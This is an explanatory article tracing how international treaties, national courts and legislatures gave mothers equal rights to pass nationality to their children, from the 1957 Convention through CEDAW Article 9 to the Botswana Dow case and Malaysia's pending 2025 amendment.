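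Those conditions were new. Orfield noted that under the old law an American father's child was a citizen even if the child never entered the country, although the child had to register and take an oath to keep the government's protection abroad. The same Act that gave mothers the right to pass on citizenship therefore weakened that right for fathers with foreign wives. Lawyers disagreed about how much. Orfield thought a child with one foreign parent became a citizen only after meeting the conditions, while the Attorney General thought the child was a citizen from birth and could lose that status later.

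The Senate rejected a clause that would have excluded children with a parent of an "ineligible" race. An American woman with a Japanese husband could now pass her citizenship to a child born abroad.

Orfield objected to the argument that letting mothers pass on their nationality would create dual nationals. Many children of American fathers already had two nationalities, and he asked why the country should accept this through fathers but not through mothers. A rule giving each child a single nationality did not have to favour men. Orfield cited Richard Flournoy's suggestion that a child born in either parent's country should take only that parent's nationality, and that the parents should agree on one if the child was born elsewhere.

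### Drafting the 1957 Convention

After the Second World War the United Nations Commission on the Status of Women took up the campaign for a worldwide treaty. The UN's International Law Commission declined to draft a separate treaty on married women because it planned to study nationality as a whole.

Delegates to the Commission on the Status of Women repeated the argument of 1931 in March 1953. Cuba's delegate wanted the Commission to go ahead with a treaty on spouses and study the children of mixed marriages later. New Zealand's delegate wanted to wait for the lawyers. She said that a treaty which did not let women pass on nationality could hardly be said to establish full equality. Britain's delegate worried that special rules for women often perpetuated discrimination, even when well meant. Britain itself had by then abandoned dependent nationality.

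Cuba's approach won. An early draft covered "married persons", husbands as well as wives, but governments' comments persuaded the Commission that too few of them would accept it. The General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social questions, debated the convention in November 1955. The United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* (1955) records that some delegates deplored the omission of children's nationality, while others thought the text already went too far, at the expense of family unity. Most replied that a short treaty on one subject would not stop anyone from dealing with the rest.

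### Articles 1 to 3

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* (1957) provides that neither marriage to a foreigner, nor the end of that marriage, nor a change in the husband's nationality can "automatically affect" the wife's nationality. A state therefore cannot strip its own women of nationality for marrying foreigners or impose its nationality on the foreign brides of its men.

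The main dispute was over the word "automatically". The Netherlands proposed that a change of nationality should not count as automatic if the wife could keep her nationality by giving notice. A woman who missed the deadline, or never heard of it, would still have lost her nationality. Only Britain and New Zealand voted with the Netherlands, while seventeen states voted against and thirty abstained. Peru wanted the article to cover marriages between nationals of two states, instead of marriages between a national and an "alien". This would have excluded the women who most needed protection, those who married stateless men. Peru's proposal failed by seventeen votes to one. The committee then adopted Article 1 by thirty-four votes to one, with Afghanistan against.

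Article 2 allows a wife to keep her nationality when her husband voluntarily acquires another nationality or renounces his own. A party to the Convention therefore cannot have a rule like that of the British Act of 1870, under which a wife's nationality changed whenever her husband's did. No state voted against the article, but twelve abstained.

Under Article 3, a foreign wife may acquire her husband's nationality, at her request, through a "specially privileged" naturalisation procedure. The committee accepted an Australian proposal to let states limit such grants for reasons of national security or public policy. The article's second paragraph preserves laws that go further and give her his nationality as of right when she asks. A foreign husband gets no corresponding privilege, which some delegates called discriminatory, with some justification. The article's defenders answered that it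 did not prevent states from treating foreign husbands equally well.

Under the United Nations text, states may make reservations to Article 3 but not to Articles 1 and 2. Uruguay signed with a reservation because its constitution did not allow it to grant nationality to most foreigners.

The *Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* took effect on 11 August 1958 and has 75 parties, according to the United Nations' status list. France, Japan and the United States are not parties. The United States voted against the draft in 1955, although its own law already separated marriage from nationality. Britain, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined and later left. Britain probably left because of the preference for wives in Article 3, since it gave notice in 1981, the year Parliament made the naturalisation rules the same for husbands and wives of citizens.

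No article of the Convention gives a mother the right to pass on her nationality. Malaysia joined in 1959 and Barbados in 1979, and neither broke the Convention by keeping its father-only rule for children born abroad. The first worldwide treaty provision on a mother's right to pass on her nationality was Article 9 of CEDAW, the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women.

### The family from X and Y under the new rules

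In the earlier example, a woman from State X marries a man from State Y and has a child in State Z, where the children of foreigners get no nationality at birth. The table gives the mother's nationality and then the child's. The last column covers the case where X and Y both keep marriage and nationality separate, as Montevideo requires, and let either parent pass on nationality.

| The husband | Dependent nationality | Hague articles | 1957 Convention | No distinction by sex |
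|---|---|---|---|---|
| National of Y, able to pass it on | Y; Y | Y; Y | X; Y | X; X and Y |
| Stateless | None; none | X; none | X; none | X; X |
| National of Y, barred from passing it on | Y; none | Y; none | X; none | X; X |

The Hague articles protect only the wife of the stateless man. The 1957 Convention lets all three women keep X's nationality, but it doesn't change any child's status. In the two bad cases the child is still stateless, even though its mother is a national of X.

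The Hague Convention may even leave the stateless man's child worse off. Under Article 15, a child born in Z to parents with no nationality may obtain Z's nationality, on conditions Z sets. Under dependent nationality, both of this child's parents were stateless, so the child could hope to qualify. Once Article 8 preserves the mother's nationality, only the father is stateless, and on a literal reading of Article 15 the child no longer qualifies.

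Even in an ordinary family, the mother is now a national of X and the child a national of Y, whereas both used to have the father's nationality. If the marriage breaks down and the mother goes home, X must admit her but can treat her child as a foreigner. The International Law Association calls a wife's own nationality a "first generation" equality issue, and the problems that arise once spouses can have different nationalities "second generation" issues.

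## Equal transmission in the courts and in CEDAW Article 9

The 1957 Convention left every state free to decide whether a mother could pass on her nationality, and most states continued to prefer the father. In the early 1960s most countries' laws still did not give women equal nationality rights, according to the *Background Note on Gender Equality, Nationality Laws and Statelessness* (2026), a survey by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and UN Women. West Germany, Italy, Britain and Japan gave up father-only descent between 1974 and 1984. Constitutional courts forced the change in West Germany and Italy. The British Parliament made it as part of a larger reform, and Japan's legislature acted after the courts had upheld the old rule.

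The Soviet Union and four South American republics had equal rules by 1931, before these countries did. *Staatsrecht der DDR* (1984), a law textbook from communist East Germany, dates equal transmission there to the constitution of October 1949, which overrode the unequal parts of the old German nationality law. An order of 1954 spelled out the rule. East German jurists had political reasons to stress this, but the order still came twenty years before West Germany's reform.

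### West Germany, 1974

Under the German nationality law of 1913, a married couple's child took the father's nationality and an unmarried woman's child took hers. For children born from 1964 onwards, West Germany let a married German mother pass on her nationality if the child would otherwise be stateless (German Embassy Wellington, *Obtaining German citizenship*, 2018). By the time the Federal Constitutional Court considered the rule, its worst effect, statelessness, had therefore largely ended.

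The Federal Administrative Court and an administrative court in Frankfurt had both concluded that the rule was unconstitutional and referred it to the Constitutional Court. The government barely defended the rule there. *Bericht und Antrag des Innenausschusses* (Entrup and Bühling, 1974), a report to the Bundestag on the reform bills, records that the government told the court it considered the rule out of date and meant to replace it. The government and the opposition had each introduced a bill before the court ruled.

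The most ambitious of the arguments that lawyers had long made for the rule was that a state may choose its citizens as it sees fit, or at least in any way that is not arbitrary. In its decision of 21 May 1974, which *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1974* (1976) summarises, the court rejected this as incompatible with democracy. State power comes from the citizens, so state bodies cannot have a free hand in deciding who becomes one. Even sensible and consistent rules had to respect the constitution's basic rights, including the equality of men and women and the rights of parents.

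This standard is stricter than a ban on arbitrariness, because a father-only rule could have failed it even with a clear purpose, such as giving each child one nationality.

Some lawyers also argued that the rule settled only the child's status and so took nothing from the mother. The court replied that citizens belong to a community they help to form and sustain, and have a legitimate interest in their children also belonging to it. It also described how German law treated foreigners worse than Germans. A mother living in Germany with a foreign child had less power to bring the child up there, and the child was worse off too.

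The court gave the remaining objections little weight. It thought the drawbacks of dual nationality were minor, and it did not accept the state's wish for undivided loyalty as a justification for the rule. It also thought that the idea of family unity was no longer applied consistently in international law and could not override equality in any case.

Under the new law, in force from 1 January 1975, a married couple's child was German if either parent was. The Bundestag also had to create a route to citizenship for children born since 1 April 1953, when the constitution's guarantee of sexual equality began to override conflicting laws.

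After the reform, an unmarried German father with a foreign partner still could not pass on his nationality at birth. According to Entrup and Bühling, the committee thought that such children usually had social ties only with their mothers, and saw no constitutional duty to treat the fathers equally. It offered the children a right to naturalise as minors if paternity had been legally established and they had lived in Germany for five years. The committee's generalisation may have been accurate for many families in 1974, but a father raising his child had no way to show that it was wrong in his case.

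### Italy, 1975 and 1983

Italy's Constitutional Court ruled on the citizenship of wives first and on that of children eight years later. Italy's 1912 nationality law took away a woman's citizenship when she married a foreigner and acquired his nationality. In *Sentenza n. 87* (Corte costituzionale, 1975), the court struck down this rule to the extent that it applied regardless of the woman's wishes. It traced the rule to the view, dominant in 1912, that women were legally inferior to men.

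The court thought the rule worked against family unity, because a woman whose job required Italian citizenship might refuse to marry, or might end her marriage, to keep it. Family unity was the obvious defence of the rule, since Article 29 of the Italian constitution makes spouses equal but allows legal limits that protect the unity of the family. In its family law reform of the same year, Parliament responded by letting women who had already lost their citizenship recover it with a declaration (Schiralli 2024).

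A married Italian mother could now stay Italian, but her children usually took their foreign father's nationality. Under the law of 1912, they took hers only if the father was unknown or stateless, or if his country's law did not give them his nationality. Like the German exception, this made statelessness unlikely. In *Sentenza n. 30* (1983), the Corte costituzionale nevertheless held the law unconstitutional insofar as it did not give citizenship to every child of an Italian mother. Like the German court, it recognised that both parents have an interest in their children belonging to the same political community as they do.

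Parliament amended the law in April 1983 and required a child with two nationalities to choose one after coming of age, which reduced overlapping allegiances without favouring either parent. The judgment also applied to births from 1 January 1948, when the constitution took effect, as the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Circolare n. 9* (2001) sets out.

### Britain and Japan

British courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament, so politicians had to make the change. Descent mattered only for children born abroad. Under the British Nationality Act 1948, a married father could pass on his citizenship to them but a mother could not. From 1964 a stateless child of a British mother could register as a citizen. Officials usually objected to going further because equal descent would create more dual nationals. The Home Secretary weakened that objection in 1979, when he agreed to use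 his discretion to register children born abroad to mothers born in the United Kingdom.

The British Nationality Act 1981, in force from 1983, let mothers and married fathers pass on citizenship on the same terms. It also narrowed access to citizenship. A child born in the United Kingdom now needed a parent who was a citizen or had settled there, and automatic citizenship by descent normally stopped after one generation born abroad. Under the old law, fathers could extend it further by registering births at a consulate. Equality was probably easier to accept in an Act that otherwise reduced the number of new citizens. Unmarried British fathers still could not pass on their citizenship automatically until 2006.

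Japan's Nationality Act of 1950 gave nationality to the child of a Japanese father. A Japanese mother could pass on her nationality only if the father was unknown or stateless. Because this exception depended on the father's status and not the child's, a child could still be left stateless. For instance, an American father who had not lived in the United States long enough could not pass on his nationality, but because he had one, the mother could not pass on hers.

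A girl named Shapiro, born in Japan to an American father and a Japanese mother, had no nationality. Her family sued. The government defended the paternal rule as a way to prevent dual nationality, and pointed out that children of Japanese mothers could naturalise on easier terms than other foreigners. The Tokyo District Court accepted these arguments in 1981 and found the rule reasonable. The Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeal in 1982. It reasoned that even if the paternal rule was invalid, striking it down would not create a rule of descent through mothers, which only the legislature could enact.

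As the High Court had recognized, a court can easily annul a penalty, such as the loss of a wife's nationality, but annulling the only descent rule doesn't help a child who needs a nationality. The German court responded by ordering the legislature to act, and the Italian court by ruling that the law's omission of mothers was the unconstitutional part.

The defence based on dual nationality was weaker. As in the earlier debates, it did not justify preferring the father, and it did not apply to stateless children.

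Japan, by contrast, abandoned the paternal rule so that it could ratify the new UN convention on discrimination against women, which it had signed in 1980, without a reservation. The legislature amended the Nationality Act in 1984 so that, from January 1985, a child was Japanese if either parent was. Japan ratified the convention that June. To limit dual nationality, the amended Act required people with two nationalities to choose between them as young adults.

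### The two paragraphs of Article 9

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) in December 1979. Article 9 has two short paragraphs.

The first paragraph of Article 9 requires states to give women equal rights with men to acquire, change or keep their nationality. In particular, neither a woman's marriage to a foreigner nor a change in her husband's nationality may automatically change her nationality, make her stateless or force his nationality on her. Most of this repeats the 1957 Convention, but the general guarantee of equality also covers matters the older treaty did not, such as a woman's right to naturalise independently of marriage.

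The second paragraph of Article 9 gives women "equal rights with men with respect to the nationality of their children". Neither the 1957 Convention nor the General Assembly's non-binding 1967 Declaration on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women, from which CEDAW grew, has a similar provision. The Declaration's article on nationality covers a woman's equal right to acquire, change or keep her own nationality, and the effect of marriage on a wife's nationality, but does not mention children. CEDAW's drafters therefore had to go beyond the compromise of the 1950s.

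The second paragraph understandably caused more trouble than the first. By 1979 many governments had already separated a wife's nationality from her husband's, so the first paragraph required few changes from them. Equal transmission would require new legislation even in some rich democracies, since Britain, Italy and Japan all still had father-only rules when the General Assembly adopted the text. The second paragraph also affected how many people would become citizens, which the rules on wives mostly did not, and it bound a state wherever the child was born.

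In its *General recommendation No. 32 on the gender-related dimensions of refugee status* (2014), the CEDAW Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, takes the view that laws granting nationality only through fathers breach the article's second paragraph. It lists the familiar routes to statelessness and adds two that depend on paperwork. The father may have died or become separated from the family before he could register the child or prove his nationality, or he may have abandoned them and refuse to cooperate. The child can then be legally entitled to a nationality but have no means of getting it.

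The Committee also interprets Article 9 as giving women an equal right to pass their nationality to a foreign spouse. This goes well beyond the 1957 Convention's privilege for foreign wives.

### Unity Dow's case

Unity Dow was a lawyer in Botswana and a citizen by birth. Her husband, Peter Nathan Dow, was an American who had lived in the country for nearly fourteen years. They had a daughter, Cheshe, in October 1979, married in March 1984, and then had two more children, Tumisang in 1985 and Natasha in 1987. The family lived in Mochudi, and all three children were born in Botswana.

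Cheshe was a citizen of Botswana, but her younger brother and sister were foreigners. They were born after their parents married, so they could not inherit their mother's citizenship. Section 4 of the Citizenship Act 1984 gave citizenship to a child born in Botswana if the father was a citizen or, "in the case of a person born out of wedlock", if the mother was. Section 5 applied the same rule to births abroad.

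Dow sued, and the High Court ruled for her in June 1991. The Botswana Court of Appeal's *Attorney-General v Dow* (1992) reproduces Judge Horwitz's list of the practical consequences for her. The younger children could stay in Botswana only under their father's residence permit, which lasted at most two years. If the government did not renew it, he and the children would have to leave. They travelled on his passport, so Dow could not bring them home from abroad without him. They would not qualify for government bursaries, so their parents would have to pay for university. Horwitz added that the law might push women to have children outside marriage, and that another mother's child could be stateless if the father's country did not accept the child. In the Botswana High Court's *Dow v. Attorney-General* (1991), he wrote that the time when women "were treated as chattels" was long past.

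The Attorney-General appealed, accepting that the Act discriminated between men and women but arguing that the constitution allowed this. Section 3 of the constitution guaranteed everyone certain basic rights, including the protection of the law, whatever their sex. But section 15, which prohibited discriminatory laws, defined discrimination by reference to race, tribe, place of origin, political opinions, colour or creed, and did not mention sex. The Attorney-General argued that the framers had left sex out deliberately, because Botswana was a patrilineal society, one that traces descent through men, and its laws needed to be able to reflect this. He also argued that the Act prevented dual citizenship, that the constitution contained no right to pass on citizenship, and that the Act had not infringed any of Dow's own rights.

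The Court of Appeal ruled for Dow by three votes to two in July 1992. Amissah, the court's president, treated section 3 as the source of the rights and section 15 as an elaboration of it. The Attorney-General had conceded that section 3 guaranteed equal protection, and Amissah could not see how omitting a word from a definition that applied only "in this section" could remove that guarantee. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the framers had stated each exception openly, often in a standard formula, so it would be strange if they had left the largest exception to be inferred from silence.

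Judges Schreiner and Puckrin dissented. According to Melbourne Law School's *Attorney-General v Dow*, they thought the text and intent of section 15 were clear enough to permit sex discrimination, so the court should not have consulted international law. Their reading has some support, since the framers listed sex in section 3 and left it out of section 15. But section 15 mentions tribe and section 3 does not, which makes it less likely that the framers compared the lists word by word and meant something by each difference.

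Amissah reasoned that custom had never been static and had always given way to legislation, so it must certainly give way to the constitution. He added that citizenship had not followed custom in the past. Under British rule, birth on the territory had decided who was a subject, and nobody had claimed that this disturbed the patrilineal organisation of families. People could go on belonging to the Batswana through their fathers while the state used another rule for citizenship.

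The government also relied on a law reform committee that had toured the country in 1986 and reported support for the Act. Amissah gave the report little weight. The committee did not disclose in it how they had worded their questions or whether they had told people that the Act might conflict with the constitution. The report also came twenty years too late to show what the framers had intended in 1966.

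Cheshe's status undermined the argument about dual citizenship. She was a citizen of Botswana through her mother and, Amissah presumed, of the United States through her father. The Act allowed such dual citizenship for the children of unmarried mothers. A child whose father was from Botswana could also have two citizenships if born in a country that gave citizenship to everyone born there. Amissah suggested that a state that wanted to prevent dual citizenship could ask such children to choose one citizenship when they grew up.

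The majority struck down section 4 but left section 5 undecided, because none of Dow's children had been born abroad. The government did not amend the Act at once and reportedly considered changing the constitution instead. In 1995 Parliament amended the Act so that a child, whether born in Botswana or abroad, could take citizenship from either parent. In 2005 it added the word "sex" to section 15 of the constitution. Dow became the first woman to sit on Botswana's High Court.

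Botswana joined CEDAW only in 1996, so the treaty did not compel any of this. The judges drew some support from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, but they based their decision on Botswana's own constitution. Germany, Italy and Britain also changed their laws before ratifying CEDAW. Of the reforms described here, only Japan's owed much to the treaty.

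### Reservations

A state can join CEDAW with a reservation, a declaration that it does not accept a particular provision. Many states have done this for the second paragraph of Article 9, and some for the whole article.

States give different grounds for their reservations. Kuwait cites its nationality law, under which a child takes the father's nationality. The United Arab Emirates treats nationality as an internal matter for national legislation. Malaysia accepted the treaty only so far as it was compatible with Islamic law and the federal constitution.

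Egypt gave the fullest justification for its reservation to Article 9. It said that dual nationality could harm a child's future, that the father's nationality suited the child best, and that a woman who marries a foreigner customarily agrees that her children will have his nationality. The last claim resembles the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Mackenzie v. Hare* and has the same weakness, since Egyptian men who married foreigners gave up nothing. Egypt changed its law in 2004 and later withdrew the reservation.

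Article 28(2) of CEDAW forbids reservations that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. In General Recommendation 32, the CEDAW Committee concludes that reservations to Article 9 are incompatible in this sense. It reasons that nationality is critical to women's full participation in society, and that other human rights treaties already oblige states to respect equality in nationality. The Committee asks states to withdraw their reservations and notes that several have withdrawn or narrowed them.

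The argument is strong on substance. A treaty against discrimination loses much of its point if a state can keep a law that openly discriminates by sex, and nationality affects where a woman's children can live and study. The argument's legal effect is less certain. The Committee's recommendations are authoritative guidance but do not bind states as a judgment would. The treaty also has no rule for what happens to a state whose reservation is invalid. The UN's International Law Commission proposed in 2011 that such a state should count as bound by the whole treaty unless it has shown that it would not have joined on those terms. A government that made its reservation in order to keep its law can plausibly claim that exception. Several European governments have objected to reservations of this kind, but have usually said that the treaty still applies between them and the reserving state.

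### What the treaty can and cannot compel

By March 2026, twenty-eight states still had laws that discriminated between mothers and fathers over their children's nationality, according to UNHCR. Twenty-five of them are parties to CEDAW. The others are Iran, Somalia and Sudan.

| Position under CEDAW | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Not a party | 3 | Iran, Somalia, Sudan |
| Party with a reservation covering Article 9(2) | 12 | The Bahamas, Bahrain, Brunei, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Malaysia, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, United Arab Emirates |
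| Party without such a reservation | 13 | Barbados, Burundi, Dominican Republic, Eswatini, Iraq, Kiribati, Libya, Madagascar, Mauritania, Mauritius, Nepal, Togo, Yemen |

(UNHCR's own list of the last group leaves out Togo, but its totals require a thirteenth state, and it classes Togo's law as discriminatory.)

Reservations therefore explain fewer than half of the remaining laws. Thirteen states have accepted the second paragraph in full but do not comply with it. Some of their laws are much narrower than others. In four of the twenty-eight states, for example, the inequality between biological parents affects only those who became nationals later in life.

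CEDAW obliges its parties to change father-only nationality laws and to report regularly to the Committee on what they have done. A woman can complain to the Committee if her state has also joined the treaty's Optional Protocol, but the Committee can only give its views and recommendations. Another state party can take a dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, unless either state has opted out of that procedure. None of these bodies can rewrite a nationality law or issue a child a passport. National courts can apply the treaty directly in some countries, but in others it has no domestic force until the legislature passes a law to implement it.

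The obligation is also narrower than a right to nationality. Article 9(2) requires a state to treat mothers as well as it treats fathers, so a state that let neither parent pass on nationality would comply. The article protects women, so it does not help an unmarried father whose child can get nationality only from the mother. West Germany's 1975 law would have satisfied Article 9(2).

Political pressure has had mixed results. The UN Human Rights Council reviews every member state's record in turn, and other governments make recommendations during the review. UNHCR counted at least 209 of these recommendations between 2008 and 2025 that called for mothers to have equal rights to pass on nationality. Of these, 192 went to the twenty-four states where women who are nationals from birth still lack equal rights, and those states accepted 28 per cent of them. Liberia and Suriname reformed their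 laws after receiving such recommendations. Bahrain has accepted twelve and the Bahamas eight, but neither has yet given mothers equal rights.

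## National reforms since 2000 and the laws that remain

Since 2000, at least fifteen countries have given mothers the same right as fathers to pass on nationality, according to UNHCR's list. Twelve acted between 2003 and 2014, including Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco, Bangladesh, Kenya and Senegal. Sierra Leone and Madagascar completed their reforms in 2017, and Liberia did so in 2022. The pace of reform has slowed a great deal by UNHCR's own dates, though the agency describes a growing willingness to reform.

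### The counts of 24 and 28

UNHCR has published a survey of these laws every year since 2012, and it produced the latest, dated March 2026, with UN Women. The agencies check each state's constitution and nationality statute to see whether a mother can pass her nationality to a child born now on the same terms as a father. In 24 states she cannot, even if she has been a national from birth and the child is biologically hers. Twelve of these states are in the Middle East and North Africa, five in Asia and the Pacific, five in sub-Saharan Africa and two in the Americas.

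The figure of 28 comes from a wider count that the agencies added in 2025, which also covers parents who naturalised and parents who adopt. Naturalised mothers have fewer rights than naturalised fathers in Burundi, the Dominican Republic, Kiribati and Yemen. Adoptive mothers have fewer rights than adoptive fathers in the Bahamas, Barbados, Kiribati, Madagascar and Mauritius. In Mauritius, for example, a couple who adopt together can pass on only the husband's nationality. Burundi, Kiribati, the Bahamas and Barbados were already among the 24, so the wider count adds four states, and the higher number does not mean that any law got worse.

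The survey does not cover the effect of marriage on a person's own nationality, where about 45 states still treat men and women differently, or people born before a reform that applied only to later births. It also classifies states by their laws rather than by what officials do. Togo is listed because of its statute, although officials there accept a mother's certificate of nationality in practice. The Gambia is not listed, because its constitution clearly overrides the discriminatory rule still in its Citizenship Act. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many families are affected, although the list is a good guide to which legislatures still need to change their laws.

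The 24 laws differ widely in how much they exclude. This table sorts them by what happens to the child of a national mother and a foreign husband.

| The child's position | States |
|---|---|
| Normally a national if born in the country; the main inequality concerns births abroad | The Bahamas, Barbados, Iraq, Kiribati, Malaysia, Mauritania |
| Can apply for nationality, on conditions or at the state's discretion | Brunei, Iran, Nepal, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, United Arab Emirates |
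| A national only in exceptional cases, such as when the father is unknown or stateless | Bahrain, Burundi, Eswatini, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Syria, Togo |
| No exceptions | Qatar, Somalia |

Qatar does give such children priority for naturalisation, but only after they have lived there for more than 25 years.

### Five ways to end up stateless

Most children whose mothers cannot pass on a nationality get one from their fathers. UNHCR lists five situations in which they may not:

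1. The father is stateless.
2. The father has a nationality, but his country's law stops him from passing it on, for example because the child was born abroad or outside marriage.
3. The father is unknown.
4. The father cannot complete the paperwork. He may have died, conflict may have separated him from the family, or his country may demand documents he cannot get.
5. The father refuses to complete the paperwork.

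Legislatures that make exceptions to a father-only rule usually cover unknown fathers, and often stateless ones. Bahrain's exception covers only fathers who are unknown or have not established paternity, so the child of a Bahraini woman and her stateless husband is stateless unless another country grants the child citizenship. Togo's exception covers stateless fathers and fathers of unknown nationality, but not fathers who have a nationality and cannot pass it on. The same gap left the Shapiro girl stateless in Japan. However, Togo's statute separately gives citizenship to children born there who cannot claim any other.

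Exceptions are harder to write for the two paperwork problems, because an official in the mother's country cannot easily tell a father who is unable to register the child from one who has put it off. Equal transmission avoids these problems because officials no longer need to know anything about the father.

### A clause, an application or an exception

Under Kenya's old constitution, either parent could pass on citizenship to a child born in Kenya, but only a father could do so for a child born abroad. The 2010 constitution gave mothers and fathers equal rights in one sentence, which makes a person a citizen, wherever they were born, if on the day of their birth "either the mother or father of the person is a citizen". UNHCR cites this as an example of how simple the drafting can be.

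Since 2019, an Iranian woman married to a foreigner under Sharia law has been able to apply for Iranian nationality for her child until the child turns 18, after which the child can apply. The authorities carry out a security screening and may refuse the application. An Iranian man's child is a national from birth and doesn't have to apply.

A permission of this kind is also easier to take back than a right. In July 2024 the Iranian government sent parliament a bill that would have limited the procedure to officially registered marriages and added more checks. In January 2025 the government asked for the bill back, saying the bill needed fundamental changes. The 2019 rules remain in force, though UNHCR reports that provinces apply them differently.

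Sudan's constitution gives anyone born to a Sudanese mother or father an "inalienable right" to Sudanese nationality. But its nationality law requires the mother to apply for her child's nationality, and a regulation requires her to have the father's permission while they are married. If the marriage has ended, she must provide proof of custody or his death certificate. A Sudanese father's child is a national automatically. Burundi's constitution guarantees equality in matters of nationality, but its statute lets a mother pass on her nationality only if the child was born outside marriage to an unknown father, or if the father has disowned the child.

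In principle both constitutions override the statutes. UNHCR explains that this may not help, because officials tend to apply the statutes, which are more detailed and practical. Much then depends on the courts and ministries. In Zimbabwe, people have challenged the old rules in court and the constitution has prevailed. In Eswatini the constitution itself contains the discriminatory rule, and in 2023 applicants asked the High Court to interpret it so that it no longer discriminates. The interior ministry does not oppose that interpretation.

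Some of these laws also keep the old rule that only the mother passes on her nationality automatically when the parents are unmarried. A Bahamian woman born in the Bahamas automatically passes her nationality to a child she has abroad outside marriage, but a Bahamian man cannot. Until recently, officials denied automatic citizenship even to children born in the Bahamas to an unmarried Bahamian father and foreign mother, so these children had to wait until they were 18 and apply. In 2023 the Privy Council, the country's highest court, held that such children are citizens from birth.

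### Kuwait's reversal and Nepal's small step

Kuwait made its law harsher in 2024. Before then, a child born there to a Kuwaiti mother and a foreign father could apply for nationality if the father had died or the parents had divorced. The government's amendments removed this option, so the law now lacks even an exception for widows, which the British Act of 1870 had. A Kuwaiti mother can now pass on her nationality only if the father is unknown or his paternity is not established, and even then the child must be an adult and the state may refuse.

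Oman, by contrast, eased its rules slightly a year later. It cut the waiting period for the children of widowed and divorced mothers from ten years to five. The wait remains ten years for the children of mothers whose husbands have abandoned them.

Nepal's constitution grants citizenship by descent to anyone with a Nepali father or mother, but other provisions remove much of this equality between parents. If a Nepali woman's husband is foreign, her child can only be naturalised, and only if the child has not taken the father's nationality. Many applications have waited so long that the Supreme Court ordered officials, in 2013 and again in 2018, to decide such cases without delay.

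The amendment of September 2025 concerns a different group, children whose fathers are unidentified or untraceable. The mother used to need evidence of this, which was hard to produce, but now her own declaration is enough. The change should help single mothers, but not women living with foreign husbands. If a father whom the mother declared unknown later turns out to be a foreigner, the state converts the child's citizenship by descent into naturalised citizenship.

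### Malaysia: a reform passed and not applied

A child born in Malaysia to a Malaysian mother is automatically a citizen. A child born abroad to a Malaysian man is also a citizen automatically if the parents are married, but a child born abroad to a Malaysian woman and her foreign husband becomes a citizen only if the government agrees to register it.

In December 2020 six mothers and Family Frontiers, a Malaysian advocacy group, challenged this in court. They won in the High Court in September 2021. The judge held that because Article 8(2) of the constitution bans sex discrimination, the word "father" in the citizenship provisions must include mothers. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision by two votes to one in August 2022. According to The Vibes' *Children born abroad to Malaysian mothers can now apply for citizenship* (2025), the court reasoned that "father" does not include mothers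 and that only Parliament can amend the constitution. The Tokyo High Court had said much the same forty years earlier. The majority's reading of the word is the more natural one, but it left the constitution's citizenship provisions in conflict with its ban on sex discrimination.

The mothers appealed again, and the government introduced a constitutional amendment while the case was pending. The lower house passed it unanimously on 17 October 2024, with 206 votes according to Malay Mail (2024), and the upper house passed it on 3 December. The amendment lets a Malaysian mother or father automatically pass citizenship to a child born abroad.

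The same bill made citizenship harder to get in other ways, which a second report by Malay Mail (2024) lists:

- Parents must register a birth abroad within one year. The Star's *Home Ministry tables constitutional amendment to citizenship laws* (2024) quotes wording that lets the government allow longer.
- Children born in Malaysia to permanent residents no longer become citizens automatically, and take their parents' nationality instead.
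- The age limit for registering a child as a citizen falls from 21 to 18.
- A foreign spouse who became a citizen through marriage can lose that citizenship if the marriage ends within two years of acquiring it. The two years used to run from the wedding.
- Foreign wives must show a basic knowledge of Malay.
- Children born abroad have to take an oath of allegiance.

The second and third changes matter most for statelessness. A permanent resident who has no nationality cannot give one to a child, and UNHCR notes that stateless people have relied on the registration route that now closes three years earlier. Because one bill contained all the changes, legislators who voted for equality between mothers and fathers also voted for these restrictions. Family Frontiers welcomed the bill's passage but called some of its other provisions "regressive".

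The amendment applies only to children born after it takes effect, so it would not have covered the children of the women who brought the case. The women settled, and on 10 March 2025 five judges of the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest court, recorded a consent order (Malay Mail 2025). (UNHCR calls this a High Court settlement, apparently by mistake.) Under the order, a child under 18 who was born abroad to a Malaysian mother and a foreign father before the amendment takes effect can apply under Article 15(2) of the constitution and will be registered as a citizen if the papers are in order. The six mothers' children keep the citizenship they already have. The order does not help anyone who is already an adult.

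Reports conflict on whether the amendment has been gazetted (officially published as law). UNHCR wrote in March 2026 that the amendment had not received royal assent or been published. Malaysiakini's *'Every day a child is born to suffer,' group laments* (2026) reports that the government gazetted it in March 2025.

The disagreement probably comes from confusing the amendment's publication with its taking effect. Another Malay Mail report (2025) records that the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, told parliament in August 2025 that section 1(2) of the amendment requires a separate starting date with the King's assent. The text can therefore be officially published and still have no effect. Aliran's *How long must our children wait in limbo?* (2026) calls the measure the Constitution (Amendment) Act 2025, which suggests that it has received royal assent, since a bill becomes an Act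 only after that. A legal database, vLex's *Act (Malaysian Legislation)*, also lists a "No. 2" constitutional amendment Act for 2025, which implies an earlier one that year. Most likely, then, the amendment has been a published Act since 2025 and is waiting for a starting date.

In August 2025 the minister said that officials had to revise the Citizenship Regulations of 1964, which have 57 provisions, and replace the outdated forms used by missions abroad. He then expected the law to apply by the middle or end of 2026. In January 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026), he expected it to apply in June or July.

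On 12 September he said that the King had already fixed the date and that the ministry would announce it after finishing some administrative work, as Astro Awani's *KDN bakal umum tarikh kuat kuasa pindaan kewarganegaraan anak lahir luar negara* (2026) reports. Four weeks later he told a public meeting that the government was ready and was just waiting for the King to set a date, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt ready to implement new citizenship rules* (2026). The two statements appear to contradict each other. The law was still not in force on 17 November, when The Star's *Govt urged to end citizenship limbo for overseas-born children* (2026) reported new calls to apply it, or two days later, when Aliran published its complaint.

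### What exclusion does to families

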